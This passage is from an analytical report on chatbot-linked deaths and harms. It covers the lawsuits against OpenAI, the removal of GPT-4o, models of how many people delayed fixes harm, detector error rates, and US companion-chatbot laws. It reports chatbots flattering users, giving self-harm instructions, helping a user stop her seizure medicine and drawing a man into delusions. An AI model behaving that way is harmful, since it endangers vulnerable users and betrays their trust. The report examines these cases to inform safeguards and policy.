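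### The users who cannot complain

Developers learn about errors partly from users' ratings and complaints. People who die can't complain, and people who leave the product stop rating it.

Suppose 1,000 people receive the same bad reply and ten suffer lasting harm. Of the other 990, 200 rate the reply, and 150 of those give it a thumbs-up. The company sees 75% approval. Even if all ten people harmed could give it a thumbs-down, approval would fall only to 71%, because a rating from someone who suffered lasting harm counts the same as one from someone who disliked the tone.

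Relatives are often the first to report such a harm, and they need time to find and understand the conversation. The table shows how long six families took to sue OpenAI after a death.

| Person | Death | Lawsuit | Approximate gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zane Shamblin | July 2025 | November 2025 | 3 months |
| Adam Raine | April 2025 | August 2025 | 4 months |
| Mathias Habib | April 2026 | October 2026 | 6 months |
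| Bowen Wan | February 2026 | October 2026 | 8 months |
| Sam Nelson | May 2025 | May 2026 | 11 months |
| Alice Carrier | July 2025 | June 2026 | 11 months |

The average is about seven months. Lawyers need time to prepare a case, so a company may learn of a death sooner, from a journalist or a relative's letter. But the table leaves out every family that never found the conversation.

Developers discover some errors quickly. OpenAI began withdrawing its sycophantic update in April 2025, three days after finishing the release. Excessive flattery is easy to notice, and millions of healthy users could see it. A dangerous answer to one woman with epilepsy is much harder for outsiders to spot. Developers are therefore likely to find common, mild errors before rare, severe ones, which weakens the case for relying on later correction.

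### How many people a delay costs

If a product harms people at a steady rate until the developer fixes it, then

people harmed before the fix = weekly rate × weeks until the fix

If 20 people are harmed each week, about 11 will be harmed before a fix that takes four days (20 × 4/7), and 800 before one that takes 40 weeks. The rate of 20 is only an illustration. At two a week, near the bottom of the range estimated earlier, 80 people would be harmed before a 40-week fix.

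The delay in correcting a fault includes the time to notice it as well as the time to repair it. Suppose a fault harms 20 people a week, and the company takes 30 weeks to notice it and ten to repair it. Cutting the repair to one week would spare 180 people. Noticing the fault after ten weeks would spare 400, even if the repair still took ten weeks.

Few fixes work completely. Let *r* be the weekly rate, *T* the number of weeks until the fix, *e* the share of harm it prevents, and *W* the total number of weeks. The number harmed is then

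*r* × *T* + *r* × (1 − *e*) × (*W* − *T*)

If *r* is 20, a four-day fix that prevents 65% of the harm leaves about 371 people harmed over a year, only 11 of them before the fix. A fix that prevented all the harm but took nearly 19 weeks would leave about the same number harmed. The 65% is OpenAI's lower figure for its reduction in undesired replies in October 2025, and serious harm may not have fallen by the same proportion.

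### GPT-4o from launch to removal

Sam Nelson's parents allege that ChatGPT refused to help with his questions about drug use and warned him of the risks until OpenAI launched GPT-4o in 2024. They say the new model began answering in the authoritative manner of a doctor. OpenAI's spokesman responded that ChatGPT's current safeguards are designed to identify distress, handle harmful requests safely and guide people to real help.

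Alan Brooks, a 48-year-old from Ontario, describes a similar change in one of the seven suits filed in November 2025. According to The Independent's *OpenAI faces 7 lawsuits claiming ChatGPT drove people to suicide, delusions*, he says ChatGPT was useful for more than two years, then changed without warning and drew him into delusions. OpenAI answered the suits as a group.

If these accounts are accurate, changing the model made it more dangerous for both men. Updates after release can break something that used to work as well as correct problems.

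#### A four-day fix

The April 2025 update was withdrawn within four days, which is about as fast as a later fix can be. If the update harmed an extra 20 people a week, the withdrawal limited that number to about 11.

But the fix only undid the update. Adam Raine had died on 11 April, two weeks before OpenAI finished releasing it, so the update can't explain most of what happened to him. According to Edelson's *The attorney who's been ahead of big tech for decades*, an article on the website of his parents' law firm, the reversal came less than three weeks after his death. It left users with a version of GPT-4o much like the one he had used. Shamblin died that July, nearly three months after the reversal.

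#### A removal that users reversed

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, then restored it for paying subscribers after they objected strongly, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). OpenAI explained in its January 2026 retirement notice that some users had wanted more time to move tasks such as creative work to another model.

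OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that some users really loved the model and that it was also "causing some users harm that they really didn't want", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*. He promised at the time to keep it available to paying adults.

When OpenAI first withdrew GPT-4o, users objected and the company restored it. The resistance came from users, not from the AI itself, as writers on AI safety often worry it will. The assumption that a developer can change its system is therefore less secure than it looks when customers have grown attached to the system as it is.

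#### The final removal

On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, explaining that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. Engadget's *OpenAI has officially retired the controversial GPT-4o model* reports that the company was also facing several wrongful death suits that mention GPT-4o.

Nearly 42 weeks had passed since OpenAI began withdrawing the April update. At a constant 20 people a week, more than 800 people would have been harmed in that time. The rate was surely not constant, because most users moved to newer models after August. If nearly everyone had used GPT-4o before then and harm fell in proportion to use, use by 0.1% of users would mean one person harmed every 50 weeks.

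The people who kept using GPT-4o were probably at well above average risk, because many of them were unusually attached to it. Wan was one of these users, and she died during the notice period, about a day before the removal.

If OpenAI had removed the model on the day of the announcement, she would have lost access to it about two weeks before she died. Nobody can know whether a newer model would have sent her back to her neurologist. OpenAI says its newer models are better at recognising situations that need urgent attention. If so, the notice period may have mattered.

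The notice gave attached users some time to prepare, but many were still distraught. Some had built romantic relationships with the chatbot, which was removed the day before Valentine's Day. Small (2026) reports that one woman told the BBC she was in tears over the "death" of her AI husband, and that more than 21,000 people signed a petition to save the model. The Decoder mentions another petition, which called for Altman's retirement instead.

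This distress deserves to be taken seriously. These users lost something they relied on, and some of them may have been as vulnerable as the people the removal was meant to protect, so a sudden withdrawal could endanger them too. This is a reason to help people through the change, perhaps with a short notice period, but a weak reason to keep a dangerous model running for months.

The removal also didn't cover every product that used GPT-4o. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, the model remained available through the API, which lets other companies build OpenAI's models into their own software.

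### Replies in defence of correctability

Fixing a chatbot protects everyone who uses it later, which is a very good reason to fix it. A product that harms 20 people a week would harm 5,200 in five years if nobody corrected it, compared with 800 if the developer fixed it completely after 40 weeks. The 4,400 people spared matter just as much as the 800 harmed, but their safety doesn't compensate the 800, most of whom never knew they were taking part in a trial.

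Another reply, which Herd's own comparison supports, is that an AI with fixed values would also make mistakes, and nobody could correct them. This reply also holds, as long as both systems start out equally dangerous. But the uncorrectable system may start out safer, because a developer who knows that a release is final has a strong reason to test it for longer. An uncorrectable system that harmed only three people a week would harm 780 over five years, slightly fewer than the correctable one. Correctability is worth having, but it loses some of its benefit if it encourages developers to release products earlier.

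Developers can also give the model instructions in advance. A rule against writing withdrawal plans for seizure medicine would work in the first conversation, before anyone is harmed. The Wan family's lawyers make this point in a passage quoted by IBTimes UK: "Defendants knew how to build the guardrail Bowen needed". Advance instructions are the best reply for dangers that developers already know about and can describe clearly.

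A rule for the model works less well against dangers that nobody has thought of or that take an unexpected form. It can also fail against known dangers. OpenAI had trained its models since early 2023 not to give self-harm instructions, yet the Raines allege that ChatGPT gave their son such instructions. A rule lowers the chance of a bad reply, but the remaining chance applies to a very large number of conversations.

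The last reply is that these losses are small compared with a catastrophe. Suppose that making AI correctable lowers the chance of a disaster that kills eight billion people by one in a million. That would save 8,000 lives on average, ten times the 800 people harmed in the example. Anyone who thinks such a disaster is a real possibility should take this argument seriously, and it may well settle which kind of AI to build.

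Keeping a system correctable doesn't justify a slow fix. A developer can do so and still repair the system in four days instead of 40 weeks, or write the obvious rules before release. Preventing a catastrophe doesn't require harm to those 800 people, and at least 789 of them are harmed because the fix is slow.

### What a court can restore

Someone who loses €100,000 can in principle recover all of it through a lawsuit, but a court can't restore what a person loses by dying. It can award the relatives money for lost income, funeral costs and the loss of companionship, which may make a great difference to a family with children. That money compensates the relatives for their own losses.

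Courts can also order a company to change its product. Nelson's parents want the court to pause the rollout of ChatGPT Health as well as award damages. Like a later correction to the model, such an order protects only people who haven't yet been harmed.

Recent cases against Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, show how large such remedies can be. The Los Angeles Times article *Judge nixes Meta's attempts to quash star witness, key evidence* (2026) reports that juries in New Mexico and California found the company's products harmful to children. In New Mexico, a judge later added more than $500 million to a $375 million award and ordered Meta to overhaul its products for young users. Meta is appealing both verdicts.

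Lawsuits may help mainly by deterring harm before it happens. A company that expects to pay for the harm it causes has a financial reason to prevent it, but only if it expects to pay more than prevention would cost. Suppose a death leads to an award of $10 million, but only one family in ten discovers the conversation, sues and wins. The company then expects to pay $1 million per death, so it has no financial reason to spend $2 million on preventing one.

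### When rules in advance work better than lawsuits

The economist Steven Shavell analysed this problem in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). He compared liability, where a company pays after causing harm, with regulation, where the authorities set safety rules beforehand, and identified four conditions that determine which works better.

| Condition | What it favours | In the chatbot cases |
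|---|---|---|
| The company knows more about the risk than a regulator | Liability | OpenAI has the models, the transcripts and its own test results |
| The company couldn't pay for all the harm | Rules | OpenAI could pay for many deaths, but the maker of a small companion app might go bankrupt after one |
| Injured people often don't sue | Rules | Many families never find the conversation |
| Running the system is expensive | Usually liability, since courts act only after a harm | Lawyers may have to read hundreds of thousands of messages in a single case |

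Shavell concluded that neither is enough by itself and that societies should usually combine them.

Families also have difficulty proving their case, because they normally have to show that the chatbot's replies more likely than not caused the death. Suppose bad replies raise the risk of death in some group from 2% to 3%. By the calculation used earlier, the replies cause a third of the deaths, or 100 out of 300. But each family can show only a one-in-three chance that the replies caused the death, so all 300 families should lose and the company pays nothing.

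If the risk rose to 5% instead, the replies would account for 60% of the deaths. All 300 families could then win, and the company would pay for 120 deaths that would have happened anyway. Lawsuits could therefore deter too little or too much, depending on which side of the threshold the risk falls.

Rules set in advance avoid this problem because a regulator can act on the average risk without deciding what caused any one death. This works only if the regulator knows about the danger. A rule on withdrawal plans is easy to write now, but few officials in 2024 would have thought to write one about sycophancy. It makes sense to use rules for dangers that someone can already describe and liability for the rest.

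### The litigation up to December 2026

The largest group of user cases is in San Francisco. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reports that Judge Stephen Murphy granted a petition to coordinate 12 suits, though the Daily Journal counted 13. Coordination lets one trial judge handle the questions the cases share. Murphy also paused the cases until the court system assigned that judge.

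The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) explains that the petition itself, filed in November 2025, covered eight suits. Five concern the deaths of Raine, Shamblin, Enneking, Joe Ceccanti and Amaurie Lacey, who was 17. All of these suits except Raine's rely partly on a California law that makes it a crime to deliberately aid or encourage suicide.

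#### Questions the courts have to settle

American law makes it easier to hold a manufacturer responsible for a defective product than a provider responsible for a poor service. OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software based service", according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). If the court agrees that it is a service rather than a product, the product claims could fail, and the families would have to rely on other claims, such as negligence.

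The companies may also invoke the First Amendment, which protects free speech, and Section 230, which shields websites from liability for what their users post. According to the National Law Review, Section 230 is very unlikely to cover a chatbot's own replies, because the families are suing over the product's design.

*Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal case in Florida against the company behind Character.AI, came close to answering some of these questions. The judge allowed claims about defective design and failure to warn to go ahead and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. Lawyers disagree about whether she also decided that the chatbot is a product. National Law Review reports that she treated it as one, while Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* describes the question as open. The parties settled before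 the court could decide whether the company was at fault.

A settlement can help a family much sooner than a trial, but it leaves the legal question undecided and may give the public less evidence about what went wrong.

Survivors may find it harder to win in court than bereaved families. A New York judge dismissed addiction claims against the gambling company DraftKings because product liability there requires a physical injury, according to Mondaq. California courts don't have to follow that ruling, but if they took the same view, it could hurt plaintiffs such as Hannah Madden, who alleges that ChatGPT led her to resign and go into debt.

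OpenAI will find it difficult to blame the model. Nelson's parents cite a California law that bars AI companies from arguing in their defence that a chatbot caused the harm autonomously.

#### Suits by states and over violence

*States Sue OpenAI, Saying its Popular Chatbot is Hurting Children* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026, accusing it of breaking consumer protection laws. The states filed separately, but Bernard and Hendrix found long identical passages in the complaints and note that the states have the same lawyers.

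State suits can deter harm better than private ones because a state doesn't have to wait for a family to find a transcript. According to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026), the eight plaintiffs want penalties, damages, changes to how ChatGPT treats young users, and the profits OpenAI made from those it harmed. OpenAI's spokesman said no system is perfect and the company would keep improving protections such as parental controls and break reminders, according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?*. Florida had sued in June. California's attorney general has also sued, but according to tv3.lt's *DI agentų veikla atsidūrė teisme*, that case is about a cyberattack by OpenAI's experimental models and is unconnected to these deaths.

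Suits over violence against other people don't concern single-conversation harm, but they could settle some of the same legal questions. A federal judge ruled in April that the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself, could sue OpenAI in federal court while his mother's estate sued in state court. The ruling was procedural, as Legal Newsline explains in *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. Mathur-Ashton (2026) reports in *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail* that OpenAI asked another court in November to dismiss suits over a shooting at Florida State University.

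The same month, OpenAI asked a federal judge in California to dismiss 41 suits over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas* (2026) reports that the company argued that ChatGPT's conversations are protected speech and that ChatGPT is a dynamic online service, not a product. OpenAI had closed the attacker's account months before the shooting but says the case didn't meet its threshold for telling the police. The judge, Jacqueline Scott Corley, is due to consider moving the cases to Canada and unsealing court records on 17 December.

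For the families in San Francisco, the main question was still unresolved at the start of December, just over 15 months after the Raines filed the first of these suits. In KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, Mathias Habib's father said ChatGPT had made his son believe that someone with his character was bound to suffer.

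## What could stop the harm before it is complete

A safeguard can protect the person in the conversation only if it acts while the harm can still be stopped. The first opportunity comes before anyone can use the model, and the last may come at a pharmacy counter or a bank after the conversation has ended.

### Testing before release

Developers can use simulated users to ask a new model dangerous questions and delay its release if the replies are bad. OpenAI and Anthropic both run such tests, but each decides for itself what is good enough.

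California will require something similar to protect children. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 1119, called Adam's Law after Adam Raine, on 10 September 2026. OpenAI publicly supported it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026). From July 2027, the operator of a companion chatbot must assess the risks to children before releasing a new or substantially changed version, and take reasonable steps to reduce them. Those risks include physical and financial harm, according to the text of the law reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026).

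An operator that relies only on public tests has to justify doing so, which is sensible because a developer can train a model to do well on those tests. But the operator writes the assessment itself, and an independent auditor doesn't have to check an existing product until January 2029, according to National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements*. The assessment also covers only children, so it would not have addressed the risks to Zane Shamblin or Bowen Wan.

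A clean test result proves less than it seems to. If a model gives no harmful replies in *n* test conversations, its true rate could still be as high as about

3 ÷ *n*

because a model with that rate would pass the test about 5% of the time. A model with a clean record in 960 conversations, the size of the whole MIRROR-Eval test, could still reply harmfully in 0.31% of them. If each of the 1.8 million people who may be at risk in a week had one such conversation, about 5,600 would get a harmful reply. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 100,000 would take 300,000 test conversations. A developer can run that many with simulated users, but real users will say things that nobody thought to simulate.

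A test for sycophancy would probably have stopped the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, but testing works best against dangers people have already noticed.

### Asking, declining and urging a call

Once the model is in use, its own reply is the fastest safeguard. The model can ask whether the user is thinking about suicide, refuse to give dangerous information, and urge the user to call someone. The leading general-purpose chatbots all do some of this.

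The 988 Lifeline also takes calls from people who are worried about someone else. It advises them to ask the person directly about suicide, listen, help keep anything dangerous out of reach, connect the person with further support, and check in later. Reviews of the research have not found that asking makes suicide more likely, though people sometimes fear that the question will plant the idea.

A chatbot can ask questions and listen, but it can't sit with someone or remove anything dangerous from the room. It should therefore find out who is nearby and help the user contact that person. In the September 2026 test described earlier, very few replies even included a question about what was stopping the user from seeking help.

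The effect of recommending a crisis line is harder to know. From July 2027, California's SB 243, the state's first companion-chatbot law, will require operators to report each year how many crisis referral notifications they issued (LegiScan, *Bill Text*, 2025). The count will measure how often chatbots displayed a crisis line, but not how many people called it or what happened to them.

The same approach can work for medicine and money. A chatbot can ask which medicine a user wants to stop and why, decline to write a withdrawal plan, and tell them to call the prescriber. It can name a cryptocurrency service without supplying a link, or check the link's address before giving it. But a safeguard built into the chatbot's replies depends on the same model that may be making the mistake. Wan's chatbot sometimes told her to see a professional but still helped her stop her treatment.

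### Switching models or stopping the conversation

One way around this problem is to hand the conversation to a different model. OpenAI said in September 2025 that it would send conversations with signs of acute distress to a slower model that reasons before it answers. Axios reported that, according to the company, GPT-5's thinking model applies safety guidelines more consistently. A false alarm only makes the user wait longer for an answer. But the switch protects users only if the software detects their distress, and the evidence that the second model is safer came from OpenAI itself.

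A time limit can interrupt a harmful conversation without having to detect the harm. Under Adam's Law, children's accounts will by default stop after an hour of continuous use and after two hours in a day, and only a parent will be able to change this. Shamblin's last conversation ran for more than four hours, so a one-hour limit would have interrupted it at about one in the morning. But he was an adult, so the law's limit would not have applied to him, and even with a limit he could have opened another app.

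A California bill, AB 1988, would make companion chatbots pause conversations in a crisis. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026) describes the version of 14 April 2026. The first time a user credibly expressed a wish to harm themselves or others, the chatbot would acknowledge the user's distress, show them how to reach 988, and warn them that the conversation may pause. If the user credibly expressed such a wish again within 72 hours, the chatbot would stop replying until a human moderator had read the user's statements in context and decided what to do. The bill had reached the state Senate by 21 May, according to CalMatters' *AB 1988* (2026).

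An earlier draft would have set the pause at 20 minutes. The newer version is much stronger because it guarantees human review before the chatbot can write to that user again. That review would still come too late for someone who acts soon after a single message, because the first statement brings only a warning.

Stopping the conversation may also leave the user with no one to talk to, especially late at night. A user who has just admitted that he wants to die may take a scripted message as a rejection. When Anthropic let some Claude models end abusive conversations in 2025, it instructed them not to do so if a user might be in immediate danger.

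AB 1988, sponsored by Didi Hirsch Mental Health Services, tries to make the pause less upsetting by barring operators from calling it a punishment. The bill's findings include the claim that pauses can reduce emotional intensity and impulsivity, but cite no study. The claim is plausible because many suicidal crises are brief, but the interviews with survivors don't show how people react when a listener suddenly goes silent.

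Whether it is better for a chatbot to stop replying depends on what it would otherwise write. A model that handles a crisis well should keep talking, perhaps only about safety and who could come to be with the user, until a person takes over. If the model has begun to praise the user's plan, it is safer for it to stop.

### What a detector gets wrong

Most of these measures start with software that decides who is in danger. Suppose a detector scores the conversations of a million users in a week, and 1,500 of those users are at risk, in line with OpenAI's 0.15% estimate. It catches 90% of them, or 1,350 people. It also wrongly flags 1% of the other 998,500, which adds 9,985 people. The detector has now flagged 11,335 people, of whom

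1,350 ÷ 11,335 ≈ 12%

are at risk. The other 88% are false alarms, even though the detector is right about 99% of the people who are not at risk. There are so many more of them that a small error rate produces most of the flags.

At 1.2 billion users, the detector would raise about 13.6 million flags a week. Reading them at five minutes each would take more than 1.1 million hours, the work of about 28,000 reviewers on 40-hour weeks. If each reviewer cost $50,000 a year to employ, together they would cost about $1.4 billion a year.

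The company could reduce the work by flagging only conversations with higher scores. The first row below shows the detector just described, and the other two show how its results might change. All the error rates are invented.

| Threshold | People at risk it misses, per million users | False alarms, per million users | Share of flagged people who are at risk | Full-time reviewers at 1.2 billion users |
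|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (catches 90%, wrongly flags 1%) | 150 | 9,985 | 12% | 28,000 |
| Middle (catches 75%, wrongly flags 0.2%) | 375 | 1,997 | 36% | 7,800 |
| High (catches 50%, wrongly flags 0.02%) | 750 | 200 | 79% | 2,400 |

Moving from the low threshold to the high one would cut the labour by more than nine tenths. It would also miss another 600 people at risk in every million users, or 720,000 a week worldwide. A company that advertises that few of its alarms are false may have achieved this by missing most of the people in danger.

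The best threshold depends on what the alarm sets off. Let *p* be the chance that a flagged person is at risk, *B* the good that a response does if he is, and *C* the harm it does if he isn't. The response is worthwhile when *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, or

*p* > *C* ÷ (*B* + *C*)

Showing a crisis line to someone who doesn't need it does little harm. If *B* is 200 times *C*, the chatbot should show it whenever *p* is above about 0.5%. A police visit can do a lot of harm, and if *B* is only twice *C*, *p* has to be above 33% to justify one. It therefore makes sense to show crisis lines freely, switch models a little less freely, and have a person read the conversation before anyone calls the police.

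### Alerting a parent or a chosen contact

OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, five months after Adam Raine died. A parent can link accounts with a teenager aged 13 to 17 if the teenager agrees. If the software then detects possible self-harm, a person reviews the messages and decides whether to alert the parent (Axios, *How OpenAI's new ChatGPT parental controls work*, 2025). The alert goes out by email, text message and phone notification.

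According to OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025), parents can also set hours when ChatGPT won't work and turn off its memory. A teenager can unlink the account, but the parent will be told. OpenAI conceded that some alerts would be false alarms but argued that alerting a parent is better than staying silent. MindSite News' *OpenAI launches parental safety controls for ChatGPT after a teen’s death* reported that alerts were expected to arrive hours after a worrying conversation, which is too slow for many crises.

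In May 2026, OpenAI launched Trusted Contact, an optional feature for adults that can alert a person the user has chosen. Before any alert, ChatGPT tells the user that it may send one, encourages him to contact that person himself, and suggests how to begin. This step may be the most useful part of the feature, because it takes seconds and doesn't have to wait for a reviewer.

Arthur Evans, the head of the American Psychological Association, endorsed the feature in a statement that OpenAI published. His association worked with the company on the feature. He said that identifying a trusted person in advance can make it easier to reach out for support. His reasoning is sound, but it doesn't show that the alerts work, and the announcement gives no figures for how many people enrolled or how they fared.

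An alert reaches someone in time only if every step succeeds:

P(help arrives) = P(enrolled) × P(detected) × P(reviewed in time) × P(contact sees the alert and acts)

If 10% of the people at risk enrolled, the software detected 80% of cases, and the other two conditions were met 80% and 60% of the time, about 4% of the people at risk would get help this way. These values are invented, but with them, perfect detection would raise the figure only to about 5%, while enrolling everyone would raise it to about 38%. The opt-in design therefore probably limits the feature more than the quality of the software does.

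It misses some of the most isolated people. Someone who has withdrawn from friends and family may have nobody to nominate, and someone who hides his distress from them has a reason not to enrol.

Adam's Law leaves this gap open for children. When an operator finds a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, the law requires it to notify a parent whose account is linked, give the child a quick way to connect directly to a crisis line, or both. The operator can therefore choose the crisis line and not tell the parent, although the office of Senator Padilla, the bill's author, lists notice to a parent among the law's requirements. If the operator later learns that the child has died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations, it must notify a parent if practicable.

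### Sending the police

In September 2025 OpenAI was still working out when to contact the police or other emergency services, for instance if it detected an imminent threat to a teenager's life and could not reach a parent.

A welfare check saved Michael Lines, but the officers who visited Shamblin left without knowing what he had been writing to ChatGPT. An alert based on the conversation could give officers that information.

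A visit can also be dangerous. American police have shot and killed people in mental health crises during visits meant to help them. Even without violence, armed officers may frighten someone who is ill or make him unwilling ever to mention suicide again. A team of mental health workers is usually a better choice where one is available and can arrive in time. Calling the police is easiest to defend when someone's life is in immediate danger and nobody else can reach him.

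### Privacy and people who stop confiding

With the low-threshold detector, nearly nine in ten people whose messages a reviewer opened would not be at risk, and many of them would object to a stranger reading what they typed. The company can limit the intrusion by showing reviewers only the relevant part of a conversation.

Alerting a parent can endanger some users, since a teenager may be in distress because of what that parent is doing to him. Under Adam's Law, an operator need not notify a parent if doing so would put the child at risk of serious harm, but a reviewer will often have only the child's messages to judge that risk by.

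Users who know that a message may trigger an alert might also stop writing such messages. That could be serious, because a chatbot can't recommend help to someone who hides the danger. Adam's Law will require operators to tell children with linked accounts that a parent may be notified, which is fair to the children but may make some more guarded.

A rough calculation shows how much of this an alert system could tolerate. On the invented values above, alerts would bring help to 384 of every 1,000 enrolled users at risk. Suppose such help does a person as much good as being able to confide in a well-behaved chatbot. If a share *s* of the enrolled users stopped confiding, they would lose both benefits, and the alerts would still do more good than harm as long as

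(1 − *s*) × (1,000 + 384) > 1,000

or as long as fewer than about 28% stopped. If the help were worth ten times as much, the limit would be about 79%. Alerts are probably worth the risk for people who choose them. Switching them on for everyone is harder to justify, because the people most likely to stop confiding are those who would have declined to enrol.

### Delays outside the chat

A delay between the decision and the act can protect people whom no detector has flagged. A pharmacist who asks why someone wants a medicine, or a bank that holds a payment until the next day, doesn't need to know that a chatbot was involved. The conversation stays private, so people have no reason to stop confiding in the chatbot.

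Restricting access to lethal means, a well-supported form of suicide prevention, works this way. A relative can do it at home by taking charge of a patient's medicines for a few weeks, even if the patient tells neither the chatbot nor the relative what he is thinking.

Banks and brokers can already delay some payments. Since October 2024, British banks have been able to hold a payment for up to 72 extra hours if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. American brokers can hold a suspicious withdrawal for 15 business days at first if the customer is 65 or older or has an impairment that leaves him unable to protect his own interests. If the Bengaluru retiree's bank had held his first payment and asked him about it, he might have looked into the firm much sooner.

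These holds depend on a suspicion of fraud, so they would not have helped Dennis Biesma, who paid real developers to work on a delusional idea. They also don't apply to cryptocurrency that the owner controls directly. Wallet software could delay new permissions by a day, at least for large sums. That would annoy people who trade quickly, but it might have given Alex time to notice the wrong web address and cancel.

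A pharmacy could find people who have stopped a medicine by ringing patients who are late to collect a repeat prescription. But this could take weeks, which would probably have been too slow for Wan.

### What the law requires

Several American states now require companion chatbots to respond to a crisis. The table gives the duties most relevant to suicide and self-harm.

| Law | In force from | Users covered | Duty |
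|---|---|---|---|
| New York's companion law | 5 November 2025 | All | Make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and refer the user to a crisis service |
| California's SB 243 | 1 January 2026 | All | Maintain a protocol to prevent suicide and self-harm content, and refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service |
| Washington's HB 2225 and Oregon's SB 1546 | 1 January 2027 | All | Detect and refer, prevent content that encourages self-harm, and publish yearly reports |
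| New York's law of October 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Under-18s, and anyone the company hasn't confirmed is an adult | Block content that promotes or helps with suicide or self-harm |
| California's SB 1119 (Adam's Law) | Crisis duties from 1 July 2027 | Under-18s | Refer the child, and in an imminent crisis notify a linked parent or offer a direct connection to a crisis line |

New York's first law also requires operators to tell users that they are not talking to a human (New York State Senate, *Prohibitions and requirements*, 2025). The reminder must appear at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours, according to Emerging Technology Observatory's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")*. Shamblin would have seen the reminder once or twice on his last night. There is little reason to think it would have helped him, since nothing in his story suggests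 that he took ChatGPT for a person.

SB 243 required similar reminders for users known to be minors, along with a suggestion to take a break. Adam's Law replaces those provisions with stricter rules for children. Oregon and Washington have gone beyond California's first law by also regulating designs that keep people engaged (Gluck, *Comparison of Chatbot Laws*, 2026). Both states also require operators to publish their crisis protocols (Morgan Lewis, *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions*, 2026). Idaho and Nebraska have passed companion-chatbot laws too (MultiState, *AI Chatbot Regulation for Minors Gains Bipartisan Momentum in 2026*, 2026).

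Whether a general-purpose chatbot counts as a companion is debatable. California's definition covers systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over repeated interactions, and exempts those used only for purposes such as customer service. ChatGPT seems to fit, and Adam's Law is named after one of its users. In the California State Assembly's analysis of AB 1988, a broadband industry group objects that this definition is too broad and recommends New York's. New York's first law covers systems that simulate a human relationship in sustained, personalised conversations, according to Mitrani in *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*. A company might find it easier to argue that a homework assistant falls outside New York's definition.

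The penalties differ too. Under SB 243, an injured person can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. New York's attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day under the first law and up to $25,000 per violation under the second. The maximum under Adam's Law is $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. For a large company, the risk of a wrongful death verdict is probably a stronger incentive than most of these penalties.

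New York's second law may also make one safeguard harder to use. El Cronista's *NY bans AI chatbots from pretending to be human with kids* reports that the law bars chatbots from asking children unprompted emotional questions, or from bringing up their health or personal details from past chats. These rules target products that encourage dependence. But a chatbot that detects five small signs of trouble over a long conversation may need to ask an unprompted question, and OpenAI's safety summaries carry earlier warning signs into later chats. In Boston 25 News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, Gluck says that several of the law's categories are broadly worded or undefined. The state can still issue rules clarifying whether a chatbot may ask a child if he is safe.

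A more basic limit of the crisis provisions in SB 243, New York's first law and Adam's Law is that none requires a person to read the conversation. An operator can meet its duty to refer a user by detecting the danger automatically and showing him a crisis line, even if nobody who could intervene knows he is in danger. AB 1988 would change that in California.
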